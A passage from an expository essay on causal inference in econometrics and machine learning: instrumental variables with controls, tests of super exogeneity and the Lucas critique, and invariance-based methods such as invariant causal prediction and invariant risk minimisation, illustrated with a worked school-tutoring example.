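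Most studies also add control variables, and this makes the LATE interpretation harder to justify. Suppose a third of the pupils live in each of three neighbourhoods, numbered −1, 0 and 1, and the shares with vouchers are 80%, 40% and 80%. An analyst who controls for the neighbourhood's number with a straight line gets a flat line at 67%, which is wrong for all three. Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *When is TSLS Actually LATE?*, work through an example with these shares, in which the estimate converges to

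(9/7) × (effect on those whom the instrument persuades) − (2/7) × (effect on those who would take the treatment anyway)

If the two effects are 1/3 and 2, the estimate converges to −1/7, so a treatment that helps everyone appears to do harm.

Blandhol and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the outcome, the LATE interpretation requires the regression to reproduce the instrument's average value for every combination of controls. It does so automatically if the instrument is unrelated to the controls, or if the analyst includes a separate indicator for every combination. Of 99 papers with controls in leading economics journals, only five ever used such indicators, and only one used them throughout. A study without them may still be right, because a simpler equation might fit. If it doesn't fit, more data won't correct the estimate. In a simulation modelled on a well-known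 study of schooling and wages, the usual estimator converged to 0.660 instead of the intended 0.430.

This condition concerns only observed variables, so data can test it. The test regresses the instrument on the controls and checks whether adding the squares and cubes of the fitted values improves the fit. It rejected the condition in nine of the 13 published studies that Blandhol and colleagues re-examined. In the study of schooling and wages, more flexible controls reduced the estimate only from 0.132 to 0.122. But in a study of 16,679 people that linked the slave trade to distrust in Africa today, they changed the estimate from −0.271 to −0.071, with a standard error of 0.091, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

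### Protecting the estimate from a mistake about the controls

Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification*, consider researchers who are right about the exclusion restrictions but wrong about how the control variables affect the outcome. Let A be a pupil's age relative to classmates, with a standard normal distribution. Suppose the town gives more vouchers to pupils who are unusually young or old, so that Z = V + (A² − 1)/2, where V is random with variance 1/2. Suppose also that such pupils do worse:

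Y = X − 0.2A² + U + W

If an analyst controls for age with a straight line, the instrumental-variable estimate converges to 0.8, although the voucher has no direct effect. The analyst can fix this by subtracting the average voucher at each pupil's age from that pupil's voucher, which leaves V. With V as the instrument, the estimate converges to 1. The analyst has to know how the town allocated vouchers, but can be wrong about how age affects marks.

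Andrews and colleagues call the general condition strong exclusion. It requires enough instruments whose average value doesn't depend on the controls, and usually also limits the number of instruments that are functions of the controls alone. They tested it on simulated beer markets in which the researcher's equation for the controls could be wrong. When the researcher's model could approximate the effects of price, only estimators with strong exclusion performed well across the cases. Andrews and colleagues know of no published estimates of demand for differentiated products, such as competing brands of beer, that satisfy the condition. Instruments that meet it may also be weaker. Strong exclusion doesn't protect against a direct effect of the instrument, because Andrews and colleagues assume there is none.

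### Instruments chosen by machine learning

The first step of two-stage least squares is a prediction problem, so it seems well suited to machine learning. In *Machine Labor*, Angrist and Frandsen (2019) tried the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and drops many variables. It worked well for choosing control variables in a study of whether elite colleges raise earnings. Which controls it chose, and how many, changed with the settings, but the estimates consistently showed no benefit.

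The lasso was less successful at choosing instruments. In simulations based on the quarter-of-birth data, it often did better than using every instrument, but older methods almost always did better than the lasso. One older method estimates the first step on half of the sample and applies it to the other half, so that chance correlations from one half don't carry over. The lasso keeps the instruments that best predict the cause in the sample, including some that do so by chance. Angrist and Frandsen also tried random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. On the real data, the results were indistinguishable from those of two-stage least squares with a large set of instruments.

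More flexible methods can also create exclusion restrictions that nobody intended. In the age example, a random forest that predicts tutoring from vouchers and age will capture the extra tutoring that unusually young and old pupils get. If the analyst then regresses marks on this prediction, with only a straight-line control for age, the curved part of the age pattern acts as an instrument. Nobody would argue that being unusually young affects marks only through tutoring. If the prediction contained only this curve, the estimate would converge to 0.6. Angrist and Frandsen found that such restrictions could produce statistically significant but meaningless estimates.

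Lennon, Rubin and Waddell (2025), in *Machine learning the first stage in 2SLS*, show that an algorithm can also predict the cause too well. If it predicts each pupil's tutoring perfectly, the prediction includes the part that comes from parental pressure, and the second step becomes the ordinary regression, with its slope of 1.333. Shrinking the prediction causes a different error. If the algorithm predicts 0.8Z instead of Z, the second-step slope converges to 1/0.8, or 1.25. Nonlinear predictions also require stronger assumptions, because a voucher can be uncorrelated with parental pressure while its square is not.

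In simulations with valid instruments, Lennon and colleagues found that random forests and boosted trees could produce more bias than ordinary regression. Neural networks could have the same bias as ordinary regression if they trained for long enough. The lasso did at least as well as standard two-stage least squares when Lennon and colleagues used it only to select instruments for an ordinary first stage. It did better than in Angrist and Frandsen's work, probably because the instruments in these simulations were stronger.

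Machine learning is better justified for modeling how an instrument depends on the controls, because both are observed. Blandhol and colleagues used it this way in a simulation, and its typical error was close to that of an analyst who knew the correct equation. Methods built for instruments, such as Deep IV, can use more of the variation that instruments provide, but Lennon and colleagues note that these methods typically require stronger identifying assumptions than two-stage least squares.

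## Tests of whether a relation holds over time and under new policies

Overidentification tests compare several estimates made under the same conditions. Economists have also developed tests that compare one relation before and after something changes. Of all econometric methods, these are the most similar to the proposal to trust the parts of a model that stay the same as more data are added.

### Autonomy

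Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explains the underlying idea with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road could record the car's top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and it is enough to hold a given speed on that road. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics hold for some parts of the car whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo called such relations autonomous, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

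He also defined autonomy more formally. A relation is more autonomous the larger the share of structures in which it holds, out of all those that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. A relation derived by combining several others can't be more autonomous than any of them, because it depends on all of them. The school's regression slope of 1.333 is such a combination, since it mixes the effect of tutoring on marks with the way parents choose tutoring.

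Haavelmo's economic example comes from Knut Wicksell's theory of interest rates. Suppose prices rise when firms invest more than households save, and a higher interest rate reduces investment and increases saving. Suppose also that banks start raising their rate whenever investment exceeds saving. Prices and the interest rate then rise and fall together, and the relation between them fits perfectly as long as the banks keep doing this. If the banks instead set a high enough rate and kept it there, prices would fall, even though the relation seems to imply that higher rates push prices up. According to Haavelmo, no formal method can show which relation to use for judging a new interest policy. The choice requires knowledge of how banks, firms and households behave.

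He distinguished a relation's autonomy, which is how well it would hold under changes that could happen, from its observed constancy, which depends on the changes that did happen. A relation with very little autonomy can stay constant for decades if nothing disturbs it.

### A model tested on new years

Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, describes an early test of a model of a whole economy on an extended sample. Andrew Marshall had checked Lawrence Klein's sixteen-equation model of the United States against data for 1946 and 1947, just after the war, and rejected several of the equations. Christ revised the model, re-estimated it with those two years added to the sample, and tested the new equations against data for 1948.

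Christ also explained why this test needs fresh data. Researchers usually choose a model after looking at the data, which he considered useful and even necessary. But the usual formula for standard errors assumes that all the restrictions came from prior knowledge, so it makes the estimates look too precise. Once Christ had used 1946 and 1947 to revise the model, only 1948 was left to test it fairly. A one-year test can expose an equation that has broken down badly, but passing it is weak evidence that an equation will hold after the next policy change.

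### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas gave the best-known version of the problem in 1976. People's decisions depend on what they expect, and their expectations depend on policy, so a new policy may change the equations that economists use to forecast its effects. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" (quoted in Hendry, 2000, *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*). This would be true even if the models' exclusion restrictions, which Sims attacked, were all correct.

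Consumer spending is one of Lucas's examples. Households spend according to the income they expect in the long run, so they spend much more of a lasting rise in income than of a windfall. Suppose a household's income this year differs from the average by P + T, where P is lasting and has variance 1, and T is temporary, independent of P, and has variance 2. If the household's spending differs from the average by 0.9P, a regression of spending on income has a slope of 0.9/3, or 0.3. More data from the same period would make the estimate of this slope more precise. But a permanent tax cut adds to P, so it raises spending by 0.9 for each unit of extra income, three times the increase predicted from the regression.

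### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

Engle, Hendry and Richard, in *Exogeneity* (1983), set out what an analyst must assume to use an equation for different purposes. Let x be the supposed cause and y the outcome. Their joint distribution, given the past, splits into two parts:

D(x, y | past) = D(y | x, past; φ₁) × D(x | past; φ₂)

The parameters φ₁ describe the outcome given the cause, and φ₂ describe how the cause comes about.

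- Weak exogeneity means that the quantity of interest depends only on φ₁, and that the value of φ₂ places no restriction on φ₁. The analyst can then estimate the outcome equation without modelling the cause.
- Strong exogeneity adds that past outcomes don't help to predict the cause once its own past is known. This matters for forecasts several periods ahead, where y might otherwise feed back into x.
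- Super exogeneity adds to weak exogeneity that φ₁ stays the same when φ₂ changes, or ∂φ₁/∂φ₂ = 0, for a stated class of changes. An analyst needs this to predict the effects of a policy that alters the cause.

Tutoring is not super exogenous in the school's regression, because the slope depends on v, the variance of tutoring. If only the vouchers' variance changes, the slope is 1 + 1/v. If the equation also included parental pressure, the coefficient on tutoring would be 1 whatever the value of v.

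In *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, Hendry, Lu and Mizon require a structural parameter to directly characterise the relations of the economy and to stay the same over time, when the analyst adds information, and when policy changes. They consider the three kinds of invariance testable, but not whether the parameter directly characterises those relations. The three kinds correspond roughly to different meanings of "more data": more observations, newly measured variables and changed conditions. No parameter could stay the same under every change (their example is atomic war), so the analyst has to say which changes count.

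### The school under a new voucher scheme

Suppose the town changes its voucher scheme so that the variance of Z rises from 1 to 4, and nothing else changes. The variance of tutoring doubles, and the regression slope falls from 1.333 to 1.167, as it did in the earlier comparison of two towns.

An analyst could still miss this if few of the pupils come from the new scheme. In recursive estimation, the analyst re-estimates the slope after each new observation and plots the results. With 1,000 pupils from each scheme, the estimate drifts from about 1.333 to about 1.222. With 10,000 pupils from the old scheme and 100 from the new one, it moves only to about 1.330. This shift is less than half a standard error, so an analyst who followed the proposal literally would conclude that the slope had stayed the same as the data grew.

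A test that Gregory Chow published in 1960 compares the two periods directly. The analyst fits one regression to all the data and separate regressions to each period, then computes

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

where S is the sum of squared residuals from the single regression, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate ones, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in each regression. A large F means that separate regressions fit much better. In the case with only 100 new pupils, a test at the 5% level would detect the change about four times in five. With 100 pupils from each scheme it would do so only about one time in three, and with 1,000 from each nearly always.

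If the voucher is a valid instrument, its covariances with tutoring and with marks both rise from 1 to 4, so the instrumental-variable estimate, which is their ratio, stays at 1. If the voucher also has a direct effect of 0.2 on marks, its covariance with marks rises from 1.2 to 4.8, and the estimate stays at 1.2. This estimate is wrong but still passes the test, and its standard error halves from 1.30/√n to 0.65/√n because vouchers now vary more.

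Other changes would have given different results. The regression column in this table assumes that the voucher has no direct effect.

| What changes | Regression slope | Valid instrument | Instrument with a direct effect of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers vary more (variance of Z from 1 to 4) | Falls from 1.333 to 1.167 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1.2 |
| Marking becomes more erratic (variance of W from 1 to 4) | Stays at 1.333 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1.2 |
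| The average voucher rises by 3 | Predicts 4 more marks; pupils gain 3 | Predicts 3; pupils gain 3 | Predicts 3.6; pupils gain 3.6 |
| More tutors move to the town (average of E rises by 3) | Predicts 4; pupils gain 3 | Predicts 3; pupils gain 3 | Predicts 3.6; pupils gain 3 |
| Parents become more ambitious (average of U rises by 3) | Predicts 4; pupils gain 6 | Predicts 3; pupils gain 6 | Predicts 3.6; pupils gain 6 |

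Changing the distribution of vouchers cannot reveal that the exclusion restriction is false, because the voucher's direct effect accompanies every hour of tutoring it pays for. An influx of tutors does reveal it, because tutoring then rises without extra vouchers. Free textbooks would also reveal it. If the school began giving them to every pupil, the voucher's direct effect would disappear and the ratio would fall from 1.2 to 1.

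Hendry, Lu and Mizon describe a similar limit. They construct four accounts of one economy that fit equally well while its parameters are constant. Changes in the outside variables can't distinguish these accounts, because all four imply the same response to those variables, but a change in one of the economy's own parameters may distinguish them. Invariant causal prediction, a machine-learning method that looks for relations that hold across environments, also depends on which changes the data contain.

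When parents become more ambitious, predictions of marks are poor even if they use the correct effect of tutoring, which is 1. A relation can therefore fail a test of constancy because an unrecorded cause has changed, although the effect of tutoring has not. Here the instrumental-variable estimate would still be 1 after the change, and only the average mark would have shifted.

### A test that finds the breaks itself

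An ordinary Chow test requires the analyst to know when the break happened. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, avoid this requirement by first looking for breaks in a model of the cause and then checking whether those breaks matter in the equation for the outcome.

In the first stage, the analyst adds an indicator for each period to the model of the cause, equal to 1 in that period and 0 in all others. A regression can't include that many indicators at once, so the software adds half of them, records the significant ones, does the same with the other half, and then combines the two sets. In the second stage, the analyst adds the retained indicators to the outcome equation and uses an F test to see whether they jointly improve it. If the cause is super exogenous, the indicators shouldn't improve the equation, because it already accounts for the cause's effect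 on the outcome.

In the school example, if the average voucher rises by 3, the regression predicts 4 more marks but pupils gain 3, so the residuals after the change average −1. In general, this gap is (β − γ)λ, where β is the true effect, γ the regression slope and λ the rise in the average of the cause. With one observation per period, the indicators can mark the date of the change and detect the gap.

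Hendry and Santos simulated samples of 300 periods in which the average of the cause shifted for the last 50. The regression slope was 2. When the true coefficient was 1 and the cause shifted by two standard deviations, the test detected the problem 94% of the time. When the true coefficient was 1.75, the detection rate was only 15% for the same shift and fell to 5%, the test's nominal false-alarm rate, for a shift of one standard deviation. Relative to the noise, the bias in the school's slope is somewhat smaller than in the case where the true coefficient was 1.75.

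The test is also less suited to changes in variance. In an earlier version of the paper, Hendry and Santos (2008) calculate that if the variance of the cause doubles, as the variance of tutoring does under the new voucher scheme, the first stage has only about a 25% chance of flagging any given period after the change. However, in their simulations, the test rarely gave false alarms when the cause's average or variance shifted but the relation held.

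Hendry and Santos applied the test to the demand for money in the United Kingdom, using quarterly data from 1964 to 1989. The outcome was inflation-adjusted M1, which is mostly cash and current accounts. The supposed causes were total spending, inflation and the interest rate people gave up by holding money. With a strict threshold in the first stage, the software kept ten indicators across the models of the three causes. These were not jointly significant in the money equation (F = 1.28). With a looser threshold it kept 37, and the test narrowly rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level (F = 1.67).

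Hendry and Santos suggest that the rejection may be partly due to the few degrees of freedom left after adding 37 indicators to a regression with about a hundred observations. They conclude that there is minimal evidence against super exogeneity. This describes the two results fairly, but it is weaker than evidence for super exogeneity, because the test often misses moderate failures in samples of this size. In their simulations with 100 periods, the test detected even the largest failure only 11% of the time when the shift was two standard deviations and occurred in the last 20 periods.

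### Breaks that the tests miss

Psaradakis and Sola claimed in 1996 that the tests of super exogeneity then available had relatively little power to detect the failures Lucas described. Hendry and Santos cite this claim, and the automatic test is partly an attempt to increase that power.

Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, say that a model is of practical value only if its parameters stay constant over the relevant period and under the policy changes being considered. But they cite simulations by Hendry and Doornik (1997) in which standard tests have trouble detecting breaks that leave long-run averages unchanged, even when the breaks are very large.

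For example, suppose each period's value of y is 1 plus half of the previous value plus noise, so its long-run average is 2. If the equation changes to 1.6 plus a fifth of the previous value plus noise, the long-run average is still 2. Both coefficients in the old equation are now wrong, yet its forecast errors still average zero. The errors are somewhat larger than before, but in a short sample the increase is easy to mistake for noise.

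Hendry and Santos show that a test of constancy can miss large changes in a simulated system of two variables. They changed every coefficient for the last quarter of a sample of 100 periods, moving the intercepts by roughly a hundred times the standard deviation of the noise, but kept the long-run averages the same. A Chow test at the 1% level rejected constancy less than 13% of the time. When they instead moved only the intercepts, by five standard deviations for a single period, the test rejected it almost every time.

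In another simulation, Hendry reversed the signs of three of the four coefficients in a two-variable system halfway through a sample of 120 periods. The tests detected the break less than 25% of the time. A model fitted to the whole sample mixed the two regimes, so an analyst using it to predict a policy's effects could get their direction wrong. Hendry and Santos recommend also estimating the model on a fairly small window at the end of the sample, which would reveal the new coefficients if it contained enough observations after the break.

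### Whether data can refute the critique

Defenders of constancy tests reply that the Lucas critique can be tested. If people act on their expectations, and those expectations depend on how the cause comes about, then a large change in how the cause behaves should disturb a regression that leaves expectations out. If the regression stays the same despite such a change, that is evidence against the critique for that equation. Carlo Favero and Hendry argued in 1992 that the critique is refutable in this sense, and concluded that shifts in averages are essential for detecting the failures it predicts.

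Hendry gives a reason why people might keep the same forecasting methods when policy changes, whereas Lucas assumed that they adjust their methods to each new policy. After an unexpected shift, a simple rule such as "prices will rise as fast as they did last time" can forecast better than a model with the right causes but an outdated average. People who use such rules don't need new ones when policy changes, although their forecasts will change. Hendry also objects that Lucas doesn't distinguish between a change made under an existing policy rule and a change to the rule itself. Only a new policy rule would give people a reason to forecast differently, and a central bank that raises its interest rate by a point while following its usual rule has not adopted a new one.

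Hendry cites a 1995 review by Ericsson and Irons as evidence that the critique rarely matters in practice. But he concedes that the failures may occur but have effects too small for the tests to detect, and that these undetected changes could be hazardous for anyone using the models to set policy. He expects the error to show up quickly after a new policy begins, because most policies shift averages, but admits that this is "cold comfort to the policy maker". The delay makes the proposal less useful, since a ministry deciding whether to pay for tutors wants to know beforehand whether the model will fail.

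British money demand is a relation that seemed to fail and then recovered. A 1984 change in banking law let banks pay interest on current accounts. Within 18 months, the rate on these accounts rose from zero to nearly the rate of about 12% on competing assets. People moved large sums into M1, and existing models forecast M1 very badly. These models had measured the cost of holding money by the competing rate alone. When economists subtracted the interest that current accounts now paid, the models forecast well again, with the same estimated parameters as before.

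Hendry, Lu and Mizon take this as evidence that the demand for money had not changed, and that the models used a wrong measure of one of its causes. The explanation is plausible, because economists would have chosen the new measure from theory alone, and it was the same as the old one before 1984, when current accounts paid no interest. But they chose it after seeing the failure, so the years that prompted the change can't fully test it, just as 1946 and 1947 couldn't test Christ's revision. The M1 series that Hendry and Santos used ends in mid-1989, when large building societies began converting to banks and their deposits started to count as M1.

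## Tests of invariance across environments in machine learning

The economists' tests start with a proposed relation, such as a money demand equation, and check whether it still held after a change. Over the past decade or so, machine-learning researchers have instead collected data from several environments and had an algorithm search for relations that are the same in all of them. Their hope that these relations are causal goes back to Haavelmo's idea of autonomy.

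### Testing every set of predictors

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, is the simplest version. It assumes that the outcome depends on its direct causes through the same equation, with the same distribution of noise, in every environment. The algorithm has three steps:

1. List every subset of the predictors, including the empty set.
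2. For each subset, regress the outcome on those predictors and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in all environments.
3. Report only the predictors that belong to every subset that passed.

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the true set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the final list contains only direct causes. So the chance of reporting a predictor that isn't a direct cause is at most 5%, however many subsets the algorithm tries.

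To see it work, suppose that parents play no part in the school example and marks are Y = X + W, where X is tutoring. After the exam, teachers give each pupil a rating R = Y + F. In the first town, X, W and F are independent normal variables with variance 1. Tutoring varies more in the second town, where X has variance 4, and the ratings are more erratic in the third, where F has variance 4.

| Predictors of marks | First town | Second town | Third town |
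|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of marks 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Tutoring | Slope 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rating | Slope 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Tutoring and rating | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

With data from the first two towns, two sets pass, tutoring alone and tutoring with the rating. Tutoring is in both, so the algorithm correctly reports it as a cause. With data from the first and third towns, the empty set and tutoring alone pass. They have nothing in common, so the algorithm reports no causes, and data from a million more pupils in those towns wouldn't change that. If the towns were identical, every set would pass and the algorithm would again report no causes.

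This caution is the method's main attraction, since an uninformative comparison doesn't produce a false discovery, but it also makes the method frustrating to use. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) complain in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* that such procedures can miss important variables or return the empty set.

The guarantee requires that the environments not affect the outcome directly. A town may affect how much tutoring pupils get or how teachers rate them, but it must not appear in the equation for marks. This is an exclusion restriction, like the one for the voucher. Peters and colleagues think researchers can often verify it. That is plausible for one of their applications, in which a laboratory disabled yeast genes one at a time and knew which gene it had disabled. The activity of one gene varied more after these interventions,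 but its relation to a second gene did not change significantly, so the second gene remained a possible cause.

It is harder to justify using towns as environments. Suppose the second town marks its exam more generously, and the rating is just the mark on another scale. Tutoring alone now fails the test, because pupils with the same tutoring get higher marks in the second town. Every set that includes the rating passes, so the algorithm identifies the rating as a cause of the mark. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a published comment on the method, welcomed it but noted that causal discovery is difficult to validate with the available data, which leaves analysts unsure whether to trust the output.

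### Learning an invariant representation

Testing subsets requires a modest number of meaningful variables. Twenty predictors have more than a million subsets, and a single pixel in a photograph is not a plausible cause. Yet image classifiers need protection against unstable relations. In the standard example, which Gu and colleagues also use, most photographs of cows show green grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A classifier trained on them will rely on the background and make mistakes when the background changes, as it does at a zoo.

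Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn the variables and the invariance together. A network first computes a representation Φ of the input, and a final step w predicts the label from Φ. If R_e is the average error in environment e, training should solve

minimise Σₑ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w minimising R_e(w′∘Φ) over all w′, for every e.

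The condition means that one final step has to be the best possible in all environments at once. A representation of the animal's shape can satisfy it. A representation of the background can't if the share of cows on grass differs between environments, because the best way to use the background then differs too. Since this problem is very hard to solve directly, the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty,

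λ Σₑ [dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1]²,

where f is the network's prediction and w is now a single number.

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes how the test case, a set of coloured digits, is made. Each handwritten digit is labelled 0 if it is between 0 and 4 and 1 otherwise, a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random, and the image is then coloured red or green to match the resulting label most of the time. In the original set-up, a quarter of the labels were flipped, so the best classifier that ignores colour is right 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored about 17% on the test, while one trained with invariant risk minimisation scored about 67%.

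### What became of invariant risk minimisation

The result led to a large literature, which soon identified problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that the method can fail to find the best invariant predictor when there are too few environments. According to Gu and colleagues, it needs at least as many environments as variables, even when every relation is linear, which would be hard to achieve for images because they have so many variables.

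The penalty has a separate weakness, which Kamath and colleagues (2021) examined in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* It only checks whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the error. A simplified version of the coloured digits shows what this can miss. Write the label, the shape and the colour as +1 or −1, and suppose that shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The best invariant predictor is 0.8 × shape, with a mean squared error of 0.36. But consider

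0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour.

This predictor also has a penalty of zero, however often colour matches the label. If colour matches 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, its errors are 0.24 and 0.30, so training favours it over the invariant predictor. When colour matches only 10% of the time, its error rises to 0.76. In Kamath and colleagues' own experiments, the failure was clearest in versions of the task where colour was the invariant feature and shape was not.

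Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, published perhaps the most damaging comparison in 2020. They built DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on new domains as the methods designed to handle them.

Recent results are similar. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tested several methods on three DomainBed benchmarks, keeping most of the network fixed. Invariant risk minimisation averaged 62.2%, 74.5% and 56.1%, compared with 62.2%, 74.3% and 56.5% for ordinary training. On coloured digits it scored 21.3% and ordinary training scored 27.2%, though both figures varied widely between runs.

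Behnam and Wang say the method scores low because it enforces the wrong kind of invariance, given that the label causes the colour. This is probably not the full explanation, because the relation between shape and label is the same in every environment, so a representation of shape alone would satisfy the method's condition. The gap between 67% and 21% more likely reflects how hard the penalty is to train and how much its success depends on settings such as the sample size and training schedule.

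Their own method chooses among three types of causal structure and enforces the matching invariance. It did better on all three benchmarks, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but its 45.2% accuracy on the coloured digits is still worse than random guessing. They chose the weight of the penalty by looking at accuracy on the test domain, which a real user couldn't do. When they trained the whole network on one of the benchmark tasks, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared.

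Invariant risk minimisation has been influential, but its practical version doesn't reliably do what its objective describes. Even a penalty close to zero does not show that a network trained with it contains causal parts.

### The largest invariant set

Gu and colleagues return to choosing among named variables, but use neural networks to do it. Their estimator, FAIR (Focused Adversarial Invariance Regularization), looks for a prediction function g that minimises

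Σₑ R_e(g) + (λ/2) Σₑ E_e[(g(X) − E_e[Y | X_S])²],

where S is the set of variables that g uses. The second term is zero only if g gives the correct average outcome for those variables in every environment separately. In practice, a second network tries to predict g's remaining errors in each environment from the same variables, and g is penalised when it succeeds.

Among the sets of variables that pass the test, invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables they share, whereas FAIR takes the set that predicts best. With data from the first and third towns, FAIR correctly chooses tutoring, while invariant causal prediction reports nothing. With data from the first two towns, FAIR chooses both tutoring and the rating, and concludes that each adds 0.5. The effect of tutoring is actually 1, and the rating has no effect. Data from a million pupils in those two towns would make the wrong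 estimates very precise, but adding data from the third town would correct them.

The reason is the identification condition, which requires that if regressing the outcome on some set of variables would give a biased answer, that regression must differ between at least two environments. The condition holds for all three towns but not for the first two alone, because adding the rating causes the same bias in both. Gu and colleagues prove that when the condition holds and the sample is large enough, the error shrinks as fast as it would if the analyst already knew which variables to use. More observations then reduce the error, but they can't make the condition true.

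If there are no hidden confounders and the environments don't act on the outcome, then, except in degenerate cases, the method isolates the direct causes only when the environments disturb every direct effect of the outcome that isn't also a consequence of another direct effect. Otherwise it returns what Gu and colleagues call "pragmatic direct causes", some of which may be effects that no environment has yet exposed. These can be used for forecasting, because their relation to the outcome will hold as long as future changes affect only the variables that past changes affected. But they could mislead a ministry, which might conclude from the first two towns that it could raise marks by raising ratings.

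### How many environments a causal graph needs

Other researchers try to find all the causal arrows between a set of variables, not only the causes of one outcome. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that if the noise is normally distributed, a base environment and two others can be enough for any number of variables. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) removes the restriction to normal noise.

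The argument is easiest with two variables, where X₁ causes X₂ and s₂ is the noise in X₂. Take the slope of the log density in the x₂ direction, and subtract its value in environment e from its value in the base environment. The result is

Δₑ = (∂s₂/∂x₂) × d/ds₂ [log p₀(s₂) − log pₑ(s₂)].

The first factor comes from the mechanism, which is the same everywhere, so it cancels in the ratio Δ₁/Δ₂. The rest depends only on s₂, so it is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for x₁ involves the noise in both variables and generally depends on X₂, and this asymmetry identifies the causal direction.

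The assumptions are strong. There can be no hidden common causes, which rules out cases like the school's unrecorded parents. The noise in every variable must also shift in both of the added environments, while every mechanism stays the same. Invariant causal prediction instead requires that the outcome's noise not shift. A researcher would need to know which of these conditions holds before deciding whether a set of hospitals or towns provides suitable environments.

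Montagna and Locatello used simulated graphs to test an algorithm based on the proof, with 3,000 observations in each of three environments. The estimated causal order would reverse about 10% of the arrows in graphs with three variables and about 30% in graphs with twenty, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Methods designed for a single environment did no better than guessing.

Accuracy improved clearly when the number of observations per environment rose from 1,000 to 2,000, but hardly changed at 3,000. This stability did not show that the answer was correct, since almost a third of the arrows in the larger graphs still pointed the wrong way. In theory, the remaining error should vanish with unlimited data, so the plateau probably comes from the difficulty of estimating densities of many variables, and perhaps from the simulated mechanisms that broke the assumptions. Going from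 three environments to five or seven also made no significant difference, and Montagna found the same with up to nine, as the theorem predicts once the first three are different enough.

The plateau isn't universal. Behnam and Wang found that their method identified one of their three structures in 68% of runs with 500 observations, 89% with 2,000 and 95% with 5,000, so it was still improving. But in these simulations, one of the candidates was always right. In another experiment, the outcome and its predictors affected each other, and none of the three candidates was correct. The method still selected the same candidate in all five runs, although its internal weights were almost evenly divided between two of them. On one set of real images, Behnam and Wang's significance test rejected all three candidates. Agreement between runs is weak evidence if every run chooses from the same incomplete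 list.

### Whether causal predictors travel better

If causal relations are stable, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new domain than a model that uses every feature. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this in 2024 on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, in areas like health, employment and education. They sorted the features by whether they plausibly caused the outcome, trained models in some domains and tested them in others. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate in the new domains than models that used only the causal ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains as the models that used all the features.

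*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) accepts that plain training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks and gives two reasons. The available environments usually don't identify the invariant features, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly. In the paper's skin cancer example, a model restricted to causes ignores symptoms, which are often very informative and may not differ much between two groups of patients.

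The three towns show how large a change must be before this caution improves predictions. In the first town, predicting marks from tutoring alone leaves an error variance of 1, and adding the rating reduces it to 0.5. If the model with the rating is then used in a town with more erratic ratings, its error variance becomes 0.25 plus a quarter of the variance of F. It does worse than the causal model only if the variance of F more than triples. In the third town, where the variance of F quadruples, the error variance is 1.25.

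Nastl and Hardt's finding means the proposal can't use good accuracy in new places as a shortcut, because such accuracy is not evidence that a model has learned causes. The finding doesn't show that the causal features were wrongly chosen or that causal knowledge is useless. The rating predicts well in most towns, but raising it won't raise anybody's marks.

Kostin and colleagues also ask when causal knowledge helps if a few labelled cases from the new place are available. They assume that an analyst has several candidate models, each fitted to plentiful old data on a different set of possibly invariant features. For linear models, the analyst can reliably pick the best candidate if its error in the new place is lower than the others' by more than roughly

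log(number of candidates)/(number of new cases).

No algorithm can reliably choose the better of two candidates below that margin, even with infinite data from the old environments. If the candidates differ by 0.01, the analyst needs roughly a hundred new cases, ignoring constants, while ordinary cross-validation might need ten thousand. Larger changes between environments produce larger margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment is very different from the old ones. This account fits the evidence better than a general claim that causal models transfer well or badly.

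### Whether invariance is a mark of causation

Cartwright's theorems linking invariance to causality depend on exact definitions, whereas a dataset contains only the changes that happened to occur. Peters and colleagues are careful about this difference, so they leave the word "causality" out of their main assumption and prove separately that direct causes satisfy it. Other sets of variables can satisfy it too.

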